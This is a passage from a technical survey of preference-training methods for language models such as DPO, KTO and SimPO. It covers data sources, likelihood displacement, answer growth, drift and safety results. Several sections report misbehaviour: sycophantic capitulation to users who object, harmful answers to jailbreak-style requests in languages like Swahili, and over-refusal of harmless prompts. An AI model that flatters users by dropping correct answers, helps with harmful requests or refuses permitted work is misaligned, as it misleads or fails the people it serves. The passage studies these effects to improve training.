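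Geng and colleagues saw this extrapolation in a deliberately simple test. Before further training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three sections lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three sections to two raised it to 81.1, because the model began turning nearly every word into a heading. When both answers in each DPO pair had three sections, the average hardly changed.

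A realistic test replaced the preference data of Tülu 3, an open chat model from the Allen Institute for AI. The original data contains answers from strong models such as Llama-3.1-70B, which GPT-4o scored at a cost of about $10,000. In the new data, a small model writes every chosen answer and a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one, so no judge is needed. The table shows the results of DPO on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, with averages over eleven benchmarks.

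| Preference data | Average of the model writing the chosen answers | Average after DPO | AlpacaEval 2 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 | 32.8 |

Training on answers from the best small pair works as well as training on the original data, although the model that writes the chosen answers is no better on average than the model being trained. Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairs of Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B, with GPT-4o scoring the answers from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the gap between the paired models' scores up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Better chosen answers helped only until they reached the level of the model being trained. Training on answers from the 72B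 model paired with the 32B or 14B one made the model worse, and the probabilities of both answers fell during training. They suspect that when both answers are much better than the model's own, this fall makes good behaviour less likely.

Both studies used the same starting model and found that widening an already large gap adds little. They disagree about whether very good chosen answers help, and the choice of test may explain part of the disagreement. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* draws its conclusion mainly from AlpacaEval 2, where scores vary far more with the data. In the table above, the Llama pair trails the best Qwen pair by 11.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but by only 2.3 on average.

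### One model for every chosen answer

DPO's best policy amplifies every difference between π_w and π_l, whether or not it has to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, examine what happens when one model writes every chosen answer and another every rejected one. Let p_c and p_r be the shares of the two models' answers that have some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points. Someone who sees only this feature can then guess which answer was chosen with an accuracy of

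½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|.

If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the accuracy is 70%, and more data from the same two models doesn't lower it.

Pairing doesn't cancel out a feature of the model that wrote the answer, because subtracting the two scores leaves the same difference between the two models in every pair. Reweighting the prompts, as BCO does, wouldn't remove that difference either. If the answers come from a varied pool of models, the difference changes from pair to pair and can average out, unless better models tend to have the feature.

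Curci and colleagues tested how the source of the answers affects training, using a preference dataset made for OLMo2-1B, a small open model. The original answers came from many models, and an AI judge ranked them. Training on this data raised OLMo2-1B's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. When single pairs of models wrote new answers to the same prompts, the average fell by 0.14 points. The original data also raised the averages of all six other models tested, while answers from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B lowered the averages of three. Using more models without a judge recovered part of the loss.

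This conflicts with the results of Geng and colleagues, and neither study shows why. Many of the chosen answers came from models with 27 or 32 billion parameters, which are far stronger than a 1B student, and Geng and colleagues also saw some harm from such answers. The shortcut may also explain why the stronger model's new answers did so badly in the APO experiments. There too, one model wrote every chosen answer and another wrote every rejected one, whereas revised answers keep much of the original style.

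### Ratings and rankings

Preferring the larger model's answer avoids the expense of a judge, and in the data of Geng and colleagues it agreed with GPT-4o 80.5% of the time. But a judge's verdict also depends on how one asks for it. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected two kinds of feedback on the same answers from Alpaca-7B. Annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose between two answers or called them equal. The researchers then turned the ratings into rankings and compared these with the annotators' direct choices.

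| | Human annotators | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one kind of feedback only | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the nearly 60% disagreement comes from ties. Among pairs where ratings and rankings both gave a clear winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. Some of this is noise, since annotators agreed with one another on only 62.7% of rankings. Annotators also looked for different things. In one case, those comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those rating the answers marked the denser one down for ignoring the instructions.

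Converting ratings to pairs loses information. Human ratings were tied for 40.8% of the pairs, and a DPO dataset would normally drop these tied pairs, but annotators who compared the answers directly preferred one of them in two thirds of cases. Splitting comparisons into good and bad labels adds differences that the ratings don't show, since 40% of the pairs where annotators preferred one answer had tied ratings.

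The choice between ratings and rankings also affects evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference model's, the rankings model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the ratings model by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the rankings model raised it by 4.3 points and the ratings model by 5.0. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both rely on comparisons, so they may favour methods trained on comparisons over those trained on ratings.

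### What developers of open models use

Tülu 3 uses DPO on pairs ranked by GPT-4o. *Olmo 3* (2025), its successor from the same institute, also uses DPO but adopts delta learning. It reports that further fine-tuning on the available strong answers no longer helped, but that pairing those answers with much worse ones restored a useful signal. For the 7B chat model, 125,000 pairs have a chosen answer from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked from the answers of 23 open models, and 10,000 more pairs are multi-turn conversations.

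In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For Olmo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO on this mix. They traced the increase to the delta learning pairs. Training on those pairs alone gave 35%, and swapping their labels gave 0.6%. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full increase.

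The pairs contain almost no conversations in which a user disputes a fact, and none in which the model then gives in. But Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of this ratio explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave in. KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and both versions of APO raised that rate at least as much as DPO, whereas SFT on the chosen answers raised it less than half as much. So changing the loss, even to a pointwise one, didn't keep the tendency to give in from transferring.

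Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a 3B model, with APO instead of DPO, according to the *SmolLM3 3B* model card. BestHub's *Smol Training Playbook*, a secondhand account of the company's training guide, describes pairs from the same two Qwen3 models that Olmo 3 uses. It also says that APO-zero suits cases where the chosen answers are far better than the current model's. That advice matches the reasoning of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues. Another secondhand account, the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), reports that APO-zero improved instruction following by 15 to 20 points on tests such as IFEval. That gain is over the SFT model, so it doesn't show that APO-zero beat DPO.

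## What goes wrong in training

Preference training can damage a model even when the labels are right. The chosen answers can become less probable, the model's answers can grow longer without improving, and a policy trained without a reference model can drift until its text degenerates. All of these problems depend on settings such as the learning rate, and using unpaired data avoids only some of them.

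### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

A pairwise loss falls whenever the gap between the chosen and rejected answers widens, even if both become less probable. Suppose the two answers to a prompt each start with a probability of 0.30, and all other answers share the remaining 0.40. The table shows two ways training could change these probabilities.

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other answers |
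|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Outcome A | 0.55 | 0.055 | 0.395 |
| Outcome B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 |

The gap between the log-ratios is 2.3 in both outcomes, so DPO's loss at β = 0.1 is 0.585 for both. But in outcome B the model writes the chosen answer a third as often as before, and nobody has judged 89% of its answers. IPO sets a target for the same gap, so its loss is also the same for both outcomes.

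DPO training can make the preferred answer less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2025) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and they found that the lost probability can go to answers with the opposite meaning. In their simplest example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes".

### How the rejected answer pulls the chosen one down

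The two answers share the same weights, so a step that lowers one of them also moves the other. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out when this pull wins. Let d_w be the weight that a loss gives to raising the chosen answer, and d_l the weight it gives to lowering the rejected one. Let g_w and g_l be the sizes of the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Finally, let ρ be the cosine similarity of these gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. A small training step then changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

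chosen: d_w · g_w² − d_l · ρ · g_w · g_l
rejected: d_w · ρ · g_w · g_l − d_l · g_l²

In fine-tuning, ρ is usually positive. The chosen answer then holds steady or rises while the rejected one holds steady or falls, provided that

ρ · g_l/g_w ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ g_l/(ρ · g_w).

Below this range both answers fall, and above it both rise. The range narrows as the two gradients become more alike.

For DPO and IPO, d_w/d_l is 1 for every pair. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and gradients grow in proportion to length, so that a 50-token answer has a gradient of size 5 and a 20-token answer has one of size 2. With d_w and d_l both set to 1, the changes are as follows.

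| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen 50 tokens, rejected 20 | +17 | +4 | +13 |
| Chosen 20 tokens, rejected 50 | −4 | −17 | +13 |

In the first row both answers become more likely, as in the running example, which has the same lengths. In the second row both become less likely. The gap widens by the same amount in both rows, so the loss doesn't show whether the answers became more or less likely.

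### Rebalancing the two pushes

Chen and colleagues' remedy, reward calibration, leaves the loss as it is and changes only the gradient. In each step it estimates g_w and g_l and compares their ratio with the loss's own d_w/d_l. It then multiplies the push on the chosen answer by

√[(g_l/g_w) / (d_w/d_l)]

and divides the push on the rejected answer by the same factor. This moves d_w/d_l to g_l/g_w, the middle of the safe range. In the second row of the table the factor is 1.58, and the changes become +1.3 for the chosen answer and −3.2 for the rejected one. The gap now widens by 4.4 instead of 13, so the correction also slows the separation of the two answers.

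Measuring the gradients over the whole model would be slow, so Chen and colleagues use only the layers nearest the output and smooth the estimates over many steps. On Mistral-7B this added about 3% to the training time.

SimPO's length normalisation has a similar effect. Its d_w/d_l is the rejected answer's length divided by the chosen answer's, which is 2.5 in the second row. If gradients grew in proportion to length, this ratio would be exactly in the middle of the safe range.

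The table shows results for Mistral-7B after one pass through UltraFeedback. MMLU-Pro and ARC are multiple-choice tests. The last column averages the three tests shown and three others. DDRO (Direct Density Ratio Optimization) is a pointwise method for unpaired data.

| | MMLU-Pro | ARC | GSM8K | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 30.2 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 36.13 |
| DPO | 11.7 | 22.7 | 37.6 | 24.26 |
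| DPO, corrected | 30.3 | 60.9 | 38.2 | 36.44 |
| SimPO | 30.3 | 60.9 | 37.7 | 36.36 |
| SimPO, corrected | 30.2 | 61.2 | 37.8 | 36.37 |
| DDRO | 11.7 | 22.7 | 0.0 | 16.53 |
| DDRO, corrected | 30.3 | 60.8 | 38.1 | 36.34 |

The jump from 24.26 to 36.44 is poor evidence that DPO needs the correction. Corrected DPO is only 0.3 points above the starting model, so nearly all of the gain comes from avoiding a collapse. A fault in that one run or its evaluation seems a more likely cause of the collapse than a steady loss of probability, which should get worse with more training. When Chen and colleagues trained with uncorrected DPO for two passes instead of one, the average was 36.84. The scores from the one-pass run are also inconsistent. The model scores at about the level of guessing on ARC, where most questions have four options, yet solves slightly more GSM8K problems than before training.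 It also has exactly the same MMLU-Pro and ARC scores as the DDRO model, which solves no GSM8K problems.

The results on Pythia-2.8B are more informative because the methods changed the model in different ways and none of them collapsed. The correction raised the four-test average from 26.9 to 28.8 for DPO, from 26.7 to 29.0 for IPO and from 26.5 to 28.8 for SimPO. Corrected DPO also won 70.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 prompts, as judged by an AI. But uncorrected DDRO had the highest average, 29.6, even though its d_w/d_l was visibly outside the safe range, and the correction lowered its average to 28.3. Uncorrected CPO, which tends to raise the probability of both answers, scored 29.2. On these tests, keeping the chosen answer probable seems to have mattered more than suppressing the rejected one.

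On Qwen2.5-7B, where training was already fairly stable, the correction added 0.5 points for DPO and changed little for most other methods.

A drop in the chosen answer's probability is not always a fault. APO-down deliberately lowers the probability of both answers when the chosen one is worse than what the model already writes. Chen and colleagues also say that preserving the chosen answer's probability isn't always best.

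### Displacement without pairs

Even in unpaired data, a good answer can lose probability when training lowers the probability of similar bad answers to other prompts. This effect is probably strongest within pairs, because two answers to the same prompt are often more alike than answers to different prompts.

Pairwise losses, unlike other losses, don't react when both answers become less likely. The table compares the weights at β = 0.1 when the chosen answer's log-ratio has dropped to −20 and the rejected answer's to −30, with KTO's reference point at zero.

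| | Push up on chosen | Push down on rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.269 | 0.269 | 1 |
| KTO | 0.105 | 0.045 | 2.3 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.881 | 0.047 | 18.6 |

Cross-entropy, the loss that BCO builds on, now acts almost entirely to raise the probability of the chosen answer again. KTO also gives more weight to the chosen answer, but its weights on both answers are shrinking, so it would recover slowly. DPO still weights the two answers equally.

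A pointwise loss can also fail numerically. As Chen and colleagues write it, DDRO's loss for a bad answer with log-ratio u contains −log(2 − e^u), which becomes infinite when the policy makes that answer twice as likely as the reference model does. The rejected answer in the running example, with a log-ratio of +2, is far past this point. This could explain the DDRO model that solved no GSM8K problems.

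Adding an SFT term on the chosen answer, as CPO and ORPO do, is a simpler remedy than reward calibration. The term adds a constant to d_w, so training keeps pushing up the chosen answer's probability however wide the gap between the two answers is. If the constant is too large, the probabilities of both answers rise.

### Growing answers

DPO's log-ratio adds up changes over all the tokens of an answer, so it favours the longer answer in the running example even though both gained equally per token. When the chosen answers in the data are usually longer, DPO can therefore lower its loss by making the text of long answers more probable in general.

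Answer length grew most in these experiments when Ethayarajh and colleagues ran DPO without prior SFT. Their models rambled and invented whole conversations. A base model has not learned where an assistant's answer should stop. DPO pairs teach it little about this because both answers end with the same stop marker, so the push up on the marker in one answer largely cancels the push down in the other. This can't be the full explanation, because KTO's two pushes also start out equal, yet its answers kept roughly the same length without SFT. KTO may have limited the damage by giving small weights to answers far from the reference point.

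R-DPO, the variant with a length penalty, adds α times the difference in length (chosen minus rejected) to DPO's margin, so a pair gets less weight when its chosen answer is longer and more when it is shorter. In the running example, the chosen answer is 30 tokens longer, so with α = 0.01 the margin rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and the weight drops from 0.426 to 0.354. If the chosen answer were 30 tokens shorter than the rejected one, the weight would be 0.5.

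Length normalisation averages the token log-probabilities instead of summing them. But it lowered DPO's score when Meng and colleagues used data without a length bias, so the response lengths in the data are worth checking first.

Training on paired answers doesn't prevent the model from learning to favor longer ones. Subtracting the two answers' scores cancels only what they have in common, so a difference in length remains. Splitting the pairs into single labels doesn't help either, because the good answers are still longer on average than the bad ones.

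### Drift in online training

Without a reference model, something else has to stop the policy from moving too far from its starting point. The evidence on this comes from both offline and online training. SimPO normally learns offline, from a fixed set of answers. In online training, the policy keeps generating new answers and a reward model scores them.

In their main experiments, Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models online to summarise Reddit posts. They replaced the usual KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which gives the objective from which they derive SimPO. A bonus based on the probability of the whole answer would reward length, since doubling an answer's length roughly doubles its negative log-probability, so they divided the bonus by the number of tokens. The table shows the results for the bonus sizes they tried.

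| Model size | Higher learning rate | Lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 10⁻⁶: over-optimised | 10⁻⁷: stable |
| 2.8B | 10⁻⁷: over-optimised | 5 × 10⁻⁸: over-optimised |
| 6.9B | 10⁻⁶: over-optimised | 10⁻⁷: stable |

With a KL penalty, training worked at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The 1B model did about as well at the lower learning rate without an entropy bonus, so the bonus does not explain why some runs were stable.

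The KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model and pulls it back, whereas the entropy bonus grows as the policy's own answers become less probable, which rewards further drift. Çağatan and Akgün tested this by reversing the sign of the bonus. The 1B model then trained well even at 10⁻⁶, but the 2.8B model still found no setting that reliably beat SFT. Limiting the size of each update didn't fix the problem at 2.8B either. The sign of the bonus explains part of the failure, but not why the middle-sized model did worst. They ran each setting only once, so chance may have played a part.

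None of this shows that offline SimPO drifts in the same way. SimPO computes its loss only on recorded answers, so the policy can't learn from new text that a reward model scores too highly.

### Drift in offline SimPO

In a smaller offline experiment, Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia-1B on the same summarisation task with SimPO itself. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which suits DPO on this task, SimPO over-optimised at every margin γ from 0 to 2. The log-probabilities of the answers dropped steeply, and larger margins made this worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO did much better. Similarly, halving the learning rate prevented most of the decline in mathematics performance in the Llama-3 models that Meng and colleagues trained with SimPO.

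Çağatan and Akgün suggest that in offline training the reference model mostly supplies a margin, which SimPO's constant γ can replace. When they trained Pythia-1B with DPO, the reference model's log-probability gap, averaged over each batch, stayed within a narrow range. But a batch average doesn't show how much the gap varies between pairs. In the running example, where the answers differ in length by 30 tokens, the reference model's gap is 41, and no single constant could replace both that gap and the gap for a pair of equal-length answers.

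Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, try to prevent the drift by changing the loss. SLIME is an offline method for paired data, and it uses no reference model. Its loss adds three terms:

- 0.1 times the negative average log-probability of the chosen answer, which is an SFT term;
- a penalty on tokens of the rejected answer that become very improbable;
- a preference term, max(0, 1.5 − Δ) · σ(−2.5 · (Δ − 1)), where Δ is the chosen answer's lead in average log-probability per token.

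The second term is included because rejected answers often contain correct grammar and valid partial reasoning, which training shouldn't remove. It rises steeply once a token's probability falls well below 29%. The third term is zero once the lead reaches 1.5, so unlike SimPO's loss it stops widening the lead. In the running example, Δ is −0.1 and the preference term is 1.50, to which the SFT term adds 0.12 and the penalty about 0.03.

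The second and third terms partly conflict. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so a lead of 1.5 requires the rejected answer's average to be −1.5 or lower, which is a typical token probability of at most 22%. The penalty starts to counteract this drop before the average gets that low. This may be deliberate, but it means many pairs will settle before they reach the full margin.

Afanasyev and Iov fine-tuned three base models on a third of UltraFeedback and used the rest for preference training. The maximum MT-Bench score is 10.

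| | Llama3.2-3B, MT-Bench | Llama3.2-3B, Arena-Hard | Qwen3-4B, MT-Bench | Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | Gemma3-4B, MT-Bench | Gemma3-4B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.56 | 7.5 | 5.40 | 32.1 | 4.71 | 7.6 |
| DPO | 4.92 | 11.1 | 5.30 | 39.0 | 5.15 | 11.8 |
| SimPO | 4.22 | 7.6 | 5.72 | 25.8 | 5.03 | 0.7 |
| SLIME | 5.49 | 9.7 | 5.93 | 39.8 | 6.15 | 13.1 |

SimPO scores below the SFT model in three of the six columns, with the largest drop on Gemma. Afanasyev and Iov attribute this to "unlearning", in which the chosen answers lose probability, but they infer it from the scores and don't report the probabilities. Gemma's MT-Bench score rose in the same run that sharply lowered its Arena-Hard score, so the model doesn't seem to have lost fluency in general. SimPO's settings may also be a cause. Its γ was 0.2, below the recommended range, the paper lists no β for it, and all three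 models used the same values.

SLIME is clearly better than SimPO here. It also scores higher than DPO on MT-Bench, but on Arena-Hard the confidence intervals for SLIME and DPO overlap on all three models, and DPO scores higher on Llama.

Removing the SFT term from SLIME lowers its MT-Bench score on Gemma from 6.15 to 5.21, while removing any other part lowers it by 0.25 to 0.41 points. Slightly changing the exponent of the token penalty, from 2.5 to 2.0 or 3.0, lowers the score by similar amounts (to 5.76 and 5.66), and the score follows no pattern as the exponent varies. Each variant was run only once, so only the effect of the SFT term is clearly larger than the noise. CPO and ORPO already had such a term.

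### Learning rate, β, margins and class weights

For DPO, β and the learning rate have to be chosen together. When the gap between the log-ratios is 10, a pair's weight is 0.007 with β = 0.5, 0.269 with β = 0.1 and 0.475 with β = 0.01. A large β therefore effectively ends training on a pair once the gap is wide enough. With a small β, the weight barely falls, so the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the policy moves.

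Liao and colleagues tested several values of β for DPO on Mistral-7B and found that only 0.01 did relatively well on MT-Bench. Some of the others scored below the SFT model. Gorbatovski and colleagues also found, in their tuned comparison, that the best β for chat data was far below the usual 0.1.

For SimPO, Liao and colleagues found that changing either β or γ could improve the score, and that γ had the larger effect. They explain this by arguing that β only rescales the gradient, while γ determines where training converges. The argument is wrong as it stands, because β also sits inside σ and so changes how much one pair counts relative to another. For example, with γ = 1 and β = 2, a pair whose chosen answer trails by 0.1 per token has a weight of 0.769, before the common factor β, and a pair whose chosen answer leads by 0.5 per token has a weight of 0.500. At β = 10 the weights are 0.881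 and 0.018, so the second pair has almost no effect on training. Developers who tune γ alone may miss better settings.

KTO will usually be undertrained at DPO's learning rate, since Ethayarajh and colleagues advise using 2 to 10 times that rate. Too high a learning rate causes displacement in KTO too, even though its loss isn't pairwise.

KTO's class weights, λ_D and λ_U, multiply the push up on good answers and the push down on bad ones, so they affect the same balance as reward calibration. This fits the sharp drop in reasoning scores that Ethayarajh and colleagues saw when they halved λ_D on balanced data. Paired data is already balanced, so only unpaired data needs the weights to correct for an excess of bad answers.

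The type of training also matters. Chen and colleagues trained a small set of added weights rather than the full model, using a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for Pythia-2.8B and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for Mistral-7B. The Mistral rate is very low for this technique, which would explain why every Mistral run that didn't collapse ended within a point of the starting model. With differences this small, the methods are hard to tell apart.

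### Variation between runs

Few of these experiments measure how much the results vary when only the random seed changes. Afanasyev and Iov used one seed, as did Çağatan and Akgün. Chen and colleagues' error margins account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

The standard deviations in the repeated runs by Li and by Melnyk and colleagues were about 1.5 to 2.3 points, which is large enough to matter. Çağatan and Akgün tried to include Anthropic-HH in their study but dropped it because DPO failed to beat the SFT model there and its results varied widely from run to run, though they give no figures.

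Rare collapses are even harder to measure. If training with a method collapsed in one run out of ten, a researcher would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse.

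## Safety, diversity and unfamiliar domains

Most comparisons so far use test scores or an AI judge's preferences, on prompts similar to those in the training data. A model can do well on these measures and still help with a dangerous request, give nearly the same answer every time, or fail on a new kind of task.

### Five qualities compared

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska et al., 2025) compared DPO, KTO, ORPO and PPO on safety, factuality, conciseness, diversity and what it calls proactivity (whether a refusal also offers a safe alternative). Every method started from an SFT model, LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm's general instructions. The comparison also included best-of-16 sampling, where a reward model picks from 16 of the SFT model's answers. The preference data combined 9,686 AlpacaFarm examples with 10,796 pairs from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF,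 each with one safe and one unsafe answer.

Llama-3.1-70B judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer. In a check on 1,920 answers, it agreed with human annotators 98.4% of the time on safety and 84.8% on proactivity. The table gives percentages at sampling temperature 1.0, except for diversity, which is the average distance in meaning between 16 answers to the same prompt. "Harmful" is the share of dangerous requests that received a harmful answer. BeaverTails and DataAdvisor are safety datasets that were not used in training. The proactivity results are for BeaverTails, and the last three columns are for AlpacaEval.

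| | Harmful, PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmful, BeaverTails | Harmful, DataAdvisor | Proactivity | Factuality | Conciseness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 | 9.9 | 60.5 | 48.7 | 0.288 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 63.2 | 66.2 | 25.6 | 0.261 |
| KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 66.9 | 31.9 | 0.195 |
| ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 | 22.7 | 62.1 | 44.1 | 0.308 |
| PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 | 46.1 | 58.9 | 56.1 | 0.302 |
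| Best of 16 | 8.0 | 45.3 | 73.9 | 20.2 | 62.6 | 33.5 | – |

DPO comes closest to leading on several qualities at once. It is the safest method on two datasets and ties with PPO on the third. It is also the most proactive, and it matches KTO on factuality. But it is the least concise, which Janiak and colleagues link to its proactivity, because longer answers have more room for alternatives. PPO is nearly as safe and much more concise, but scores about 7 points lower than DPO on factuality. KTO remains safe on familiar requests, but its safety drops sharply on new ones.

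Some of these differences probably come from the training settings. Janiak and colleagues report tuning only PPO's KL penalty. KTO used DPO's learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is low for KTO. ORPO kept its SFT term after a separate SFT stage, a combination that lowered its win rates in the eight-loss comparison. The SFT model was trained on no safety data, so the gap between it and the other models reflects the data as well as the methods.

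KTO was apparently trained on the same pairs, split into single answers. Splitting the safety pairs loses little information because each answer was already labeled safe or unsafe individually. But every dangerous request still came with one good and one bad answer, so the result provides no evidence about how KTO performs on unpaired feedback.

None of the models often refused ordinary instructions. The highest rate of false refusals was 5.2%, for PPO on AlpacaEval. But ordinary instructions are an easy test. *CompassDPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO for safety training, reports that all the safety-trained models it tested often refused OR-Bench prompts that look suspicious but are harmless.

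Temperature affected diversity far more than the choice of method. On a combined diversity score for AlpacaEval, DPO's score rose from 0.199 at temperature 0.1 to 0.522 at 1.0. At 1.0, all the methods scored between 0.500 and 0.559.

### Safety in languages outside the training data

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used SimPO and other preference methods as baselines for their own method. They trained on harmful requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested in ten languages. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first three columns give the percentage of harmful requests in the MultiJail test that succeeded, and the last gives accuracy on MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test. rDPO is a version of DPO designed for noisy labels.

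| | All ten languages | Swahili | Average of the other nine | MMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.2 | 69.5 | 15.8 | 48.2 |
| SFT | 8.5 | 50.8 | 3.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO | 8.4 | 53.3 | 3.5 | 41.5 |
| rDPO | 6.1 | 29.5 | 3.5 | 22.9 |
| KTO | 7.0 | 43.8 | 2.9 | 33.8 |
| R-DPO | 9.1 | 57.1 | 3.8 | 42.3 |
| ORPO | 11.1 | 77.5 | 3.7 | 34.9 |
| SimPO | 11.1 | 77.1 | 3.7 | 35.3 |

ORPO and SimPO have the worst scores in the first column, almost entirely because of Swahili, which was not among the training languages. In the other nine languages, the methods are within a point of each other. ORPO and SimPO are also the two methods without a reference model, and the two that made Swahili less safe than before training. The missing reference model may be the reason, but a single language on a single model can't establish that. On Qwen-3-8B, the preference methods all scored between 18.7% and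 20.6%, and Swahili stayed near 95% for each. Qin and colleagues count unintelligible answers as successful attacks, and they attribute Qwen's high Swahili figures mainly to such answers.

The methods that made Llama safest also greatly reduced its knowledge. MMMLU accuracy fell by 25 points with rDPO and 14 with KTO, but by less than 7 with DPO. None of the preference methods lowered MMMLU accuracy on Qwen-3-8B, so the drop depends on how well the training suited the model as well as on the loss function. KTO again learned from paired data. Qin and colleagues list it among the methods that needed two contrasting answers per request. Generating and translating this data cost about $1,200.

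### What the safety data contains

In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the lowest loss KTO can reach is 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the good and bad records. TV is 0 if the two kinds of record are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. The lowest loss for BCO is log 4 − 2 · JS, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how distinguishable the two kinds are. If one feature occurs in 90% of good records and 10% of bad ones, and nothing else separates them, TV is 0.8 and the lowest losses are 0.2 for KTO and 0.65 for BCO.

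Each record includes both the prompt and the answer, so in unpaired data a difference between the good and bad prompts also adds to the distance. The theorem lets the implicit reward take any value for any record. But a real policy's answer probabilities for each prompt must add up to 1, which limits how far it can separate whole prompts.

DPO has no such exact formula. Haldar and colleagues define a divergence from its loss and find that it levels off when the two distributions are far apart, so they expect DPO to be weaker for safety training. Janiak and colleagues found evidence against this. Haldar and colleagues' theory describes the lowest reachable loss, but methods with different minimum losses can still produce equally safe models after a few passes through the data.

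In ordinary preference data, a harmless request has two helpful answers, one better than the other, and a dangerous request has a refusal preferred to a harmful answer. Refusals therefore appear only as preferred answers, and nothing directly discourages refusing harmless requests. Haldar and colleagues recommend compliance–refusal data instead, in which a harmless request has a helpful answer preferred to a refusal. They report that models trained on it were more robust to attacks.

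DPO's effect on refusals varies widely with the data and the starting model:

- *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) trained models in Hausa. Adding DPO after SFT cut refusals of harmless prompts to 11%, and the models still refused every harmful one. But 94 to 95% of the refusals were badly written. The loss only has to favour a refusal over a harmful answer, so it gives little incentive to write good Hausa.
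- *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) used votes from Chatbot Arena, and DPO made the models refuse 6.8 to 9.1 percentage points fewer harmful prompts than after SFT.
- *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to make a small Portuguese model refuse harmful requests with DPO. All three failed. In one, the training metrics were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 new requests.

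### From Reddit posts to news articles

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on preferences from one domain and tested them on another. The widest shift was from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news articles. They used GPT-5-nano to compare the models' summaries with those in the datasets.

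Trained only on Reddit data, Llama with SFT and DPO won 89.9% of comparisons on Reddit posts but 58.1% on news. KTO fell from 81.1% to 51.1% and GRPO from 62.6% to 58.8%, while PPO rose from 44.3% to 59.7%. ORPO scored below 50% on news both with and without an SFT stage.

DPO, GRPO and PPO score about equally on news in the study by Karouzos and colleagues, who conclude from the large gaps between Reddit and news scores that offline methods are brittle. DPO's gap is larger because it does much better on Reddit posts, so a developer who needs news summaries loses almost nothing by choosing it. Comparing scores across domains also makes DPO and KTO look better than they are in the study by Janiak and colleagues, who call their conciseness on Reddit summaries exceptional. The two methods score 53.4% and 52.9% there, in line with 52.9% for SFT and 53.7% for PPO. The change looks good only because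 they score low on the familiar instructions.

The researchers then tried three ways of adapting Llama to news. Two changed the data for the SFT stage and kept the Reddit preferences. In the third, called pseudo-labelling, Llama-3.3-70B wrote new summaries of news articles. The researchers used these as the chosen answers and the original summaries as the rejected ones. For KTO, they split the pairs into single answers. The table gives win rates on news in per cent, with semantic diversity in brackets.

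| | SFT only | DPO | KTO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit data only | 36.1 (0.46) | 58.1 (0.24) | 51.1 (0.41) | 58.8 (0.35) |
| SFT on both domains | 57.3 (0.31) | 68.5 (0.21) | 55.4 (0.31) | 60.7 (0.30) |
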